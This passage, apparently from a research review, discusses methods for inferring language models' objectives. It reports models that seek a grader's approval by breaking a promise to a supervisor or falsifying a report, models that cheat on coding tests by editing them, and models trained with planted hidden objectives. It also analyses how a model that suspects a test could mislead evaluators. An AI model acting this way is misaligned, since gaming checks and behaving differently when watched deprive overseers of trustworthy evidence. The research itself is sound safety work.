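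The method Beigi and colleagues tested gives a single best-fitting reward, without a posterior. They compared it with other ways of reproducing the trained model. One of these, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model without building a separate reward, and it reproduced the behaviour slightly better. They did not examine whether a different kind of objective, or none, would explain the behaviour equally well.

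### Being truthful and being kind

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, assume several competing goals from the start. They asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five. There were eight possible answers, made up of four descriptions and their negations. A psychological model of polite speech, which Yoon and colleagues developed for people in 2020, gives each answer $u$ a value when the true rating is $s$:

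$$U(u,s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms measure how well the answer conveys the rating, how good it makes the listener feel, and how far it makes the speaker seem to have the intended balance of honesty and kindness. A fourth parameter sets that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. Boltzmann-rational choice, which adds a fifth parameter, turns the values into probabilities. Murthy and colleagues gave all five parameters a uniform prior and sampled from the posterior.

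Some results are what we would expect if the parameters measured something real. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the parameters in the expected directions, and by more than they do in people. Letting a model reason briefly before it answered shifted the projected balance by 0.23 towards information. In eight training runs on open models, most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model appeared to matter more than the preference data or the training method. This supports using a system's starting point, as well as its reward, to set a prior over its objectives.

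Murthy and colleagues checked the fit by predicting held-out answers. The average squared error was 0.03 with the fitted parameters and 0.06 with random ones. Random weights are easy to beat, and they use the same model structure, so the comparison shows that the weights matter but not that three competing goals explain the answers better than two would. A harder test would use a model with no goals, such as a fixed probability for each answer at each rating. That model has 35 free parameters, so the marginal likelihood would penalise it heavily, and it would be preferred only if the answers had a pattern that the three goals could not produce.

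### Beliefs as well as objectives

What an action reveals about an objective depends on what the system believes. Suppose a language model declines to recommend a kidney test. If it estimates the patient's chance of disease at 8 per cent, declining makes sense only if its objective treats a missed case as less than 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary test. At an estimate of 30 per cent, that threshold falls to about 2.3.

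Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a language model acts as if it had such a belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 different questions, including requests for a probability, decisions, and bets at stated odds. In their model, a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 represents the belief about a case, and the probability of saying yes to question $j$ follows

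$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = a_j + b_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

They inferred $z$ from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly. The predictions stayed accurate for questions in a form or from an area not used in the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable and also reacted to wording, often requiring more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

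Unlike the studies above, Smolin and Wilder's study compared structures. They tried a version with two hidden numbers per case and another with a more flexible link between belief and answer. Across all 27 combinations of model and area, neither predicted held-out answers noticeably better than the simple structure. This is good evidence for the simple structure, at least against those two alternatives. It provides little evidence about objectives, however, because most of the decision questions stated the costs or payoffs, which left little room for a model to act on its own priorities.

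Beliefs can also explain behaviour that looks like a mistake. Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to decode a map of the board from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. Roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the map's cells were correct, and the decoded goal was on average less than two cells from its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real board, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been best on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the model's errors come from a faulty picture of the board. An observer who saw only the moves might attribute those errors to noise or to a second goal.

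This evidence is hard to assess without knowing how often a wrong move would match the map by chance. On an open board, two of the four moves are often equally good, so many wrong moves would match even an unrelated map. The match rate fell to 37.4 per cent in mazes, where usually only one move is best. In preliminary experiments, changing the model's activity where the researchers had decoded the map, one layer at a time, did not change its moves.

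A faulty map is a poor explanation for another result from Arghal and colleagues. They built boards with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. With about 100 runs, the Bayes factor for an unknown preference over complete indifference is about 40. The model completed 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same boards without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it associates keys with progress in games. The result is evidence that the model is attracted to keys but, like its detours on other boards, doesn't show that collecting them is a goal.

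### Setting the grader against the developer

A language model whose objective is its grader's approval behaves the same as one whose objective is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these objectives by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and about the developers.

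Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only the grader's criteria and the leadership's wishes, never how an AI system behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish by breaking that promise.

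The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table compares the predictions of three simple hypotheses with how often each version broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | breaks it more | breaks it less |
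| Follows leadership | breaks it less | breaks it more |
| Follows neither | same rate | same rate |
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

Each percentage is based on about 300 runs. With uniform priors, the Bayes factor favouring two different rates over one shared rate is about 670 for the early version and about 10⁸⁹ for the late one. Both differences point towards the grader. But the factors overstate the evidence because they treat the runs as independent. All the runs in a condition appear to come from one fine-tuned copy, so an accident in that copy's training would affect them all.

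Other experiments make an accident less likely. The late version was also more sensitive to the grader in a task that gave it an incentive to falsify a report. Before testing honesty, Højmark and colleagues had also tried the method on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against each other in pairs, using 36 fine-tuned models for each of four stages of training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over every other party grew during training, while preferences between the other three changed comparatively little. If the late version had only become better at learning from documents, those preferences should have grown too.

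Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing rival objectives, although it measures a difference in behaviour and does not calculate posterior probabilities. The researchers note that something missing from their list of parties, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does. They also cannot use the method to distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, since both make the same choices here. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models.

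### Objectives that researchers planted

Nobody knows o3's true objective, so nobody can check an inference about it directly. Researchers can instead train a language model to pursue an objective they choose, then test whether the method finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They used invented documents to teach the model what reward models prefer, and it then behaved accordingly. A planted objective lets researchers estimate how often a method gives the right answer. The method's own posterior can't provide that estimate if the planner or the list of hypotheses is wrong.

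Højmark and colleagues found a serious flaw in their first experimental design by testing it on models with planted objectives. They had trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The design used documents that described only one party's preference at a time, and all three versions changed their behaviour by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed that they inferred what their own party would want from the preference they had read about. For example, the version that wanted to please leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that leadership would want to comply, and adopted it. Without the planted objectives, the researchers could have mistaken this behaviour for a general wish to please everybody.

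Giving two parties opposite preferences largely solved the problem of telling objectives apart. In each of four coding tests, the method compared each of three planted objectives with three rivals, and it favoured the planted one in 33 of the 36 comparisons. All three failures involved the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers think the training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

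The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users in all four tests, but the version trained to please users did so in three of the four. A model that seeks the grader's approval is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to favour the grader as one that seeks users' approval. The size of the preference is more informative than its direction, because the preference was large in the version trained to please the grader and small in the other.

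Models that someone else has trained are a stricter test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In one, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, a version of the open model Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had independently judged that reward-seeking was stronger in the gpt-oss-120b version.

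Methods that detect planted objectives may work less well on natural ones. Højmark and colleagues warn that the limited training they gave their three model versions probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences. An objective that developed over a long training run might be harder to detect, especially if the model had also learned when to hide it.

### When a system suspects a test

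Suppose one hypothesis is that a system wants to do its task, and that it behaves properly with probability 0.95 whether or not anybody is testing it. The other is that it wants approval, and that it behaves properly with probability 0.95 if it suspects a test and 0.5 otherwise. If $s$ is the probability that it suspects a test, the second hypothesis gives proper behaviour in a test a probability of

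$$P(\text{proper} \mid \text{approval}) = 0.95\,s + 0.5\,(1-s)$$

As $s$ approaches 1, both hypotheses predict the same result and the test can no longer distinguish them. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of the task after the system behaved properly in all ten tests.

| Probability of suspicion | Suspicion arises separately in each test | The system suspects all ten tests or none |
|---|---|---|
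| 0 | 613 | 613 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The right-hand column is more worrying. If the tests share a feature that reveals them as tests, the Bayes factor can never exceed $1/s$, however many tests the observer runs. At $s = 0.5$, a thousand perfect results would give a factor of at most two. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 recognised traditional evaluations almost every time suggests that $s$ is close to 1 for some test sets. An observer whose hypotheses don't allow for the system suspecting a test would calculate a factor of 613 from the same ten results.

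A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lead an observer to infer the wrong objective. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences openly in a test, some models recognised what was being measured. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, which produces the same result an observer would expect from a model that cares about users. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead.

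This is one reason the researchers taught the models their beliefs through fine-tuning. If a model has already absorbed a false belief about its grader, the prompt doesn't need to contain anything suspicious. Højmark and colleagues searched all the resulting runs and found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted beliefs. They are unsure whether this will last, since a more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs and hide the preferences the test was meant to reveal.
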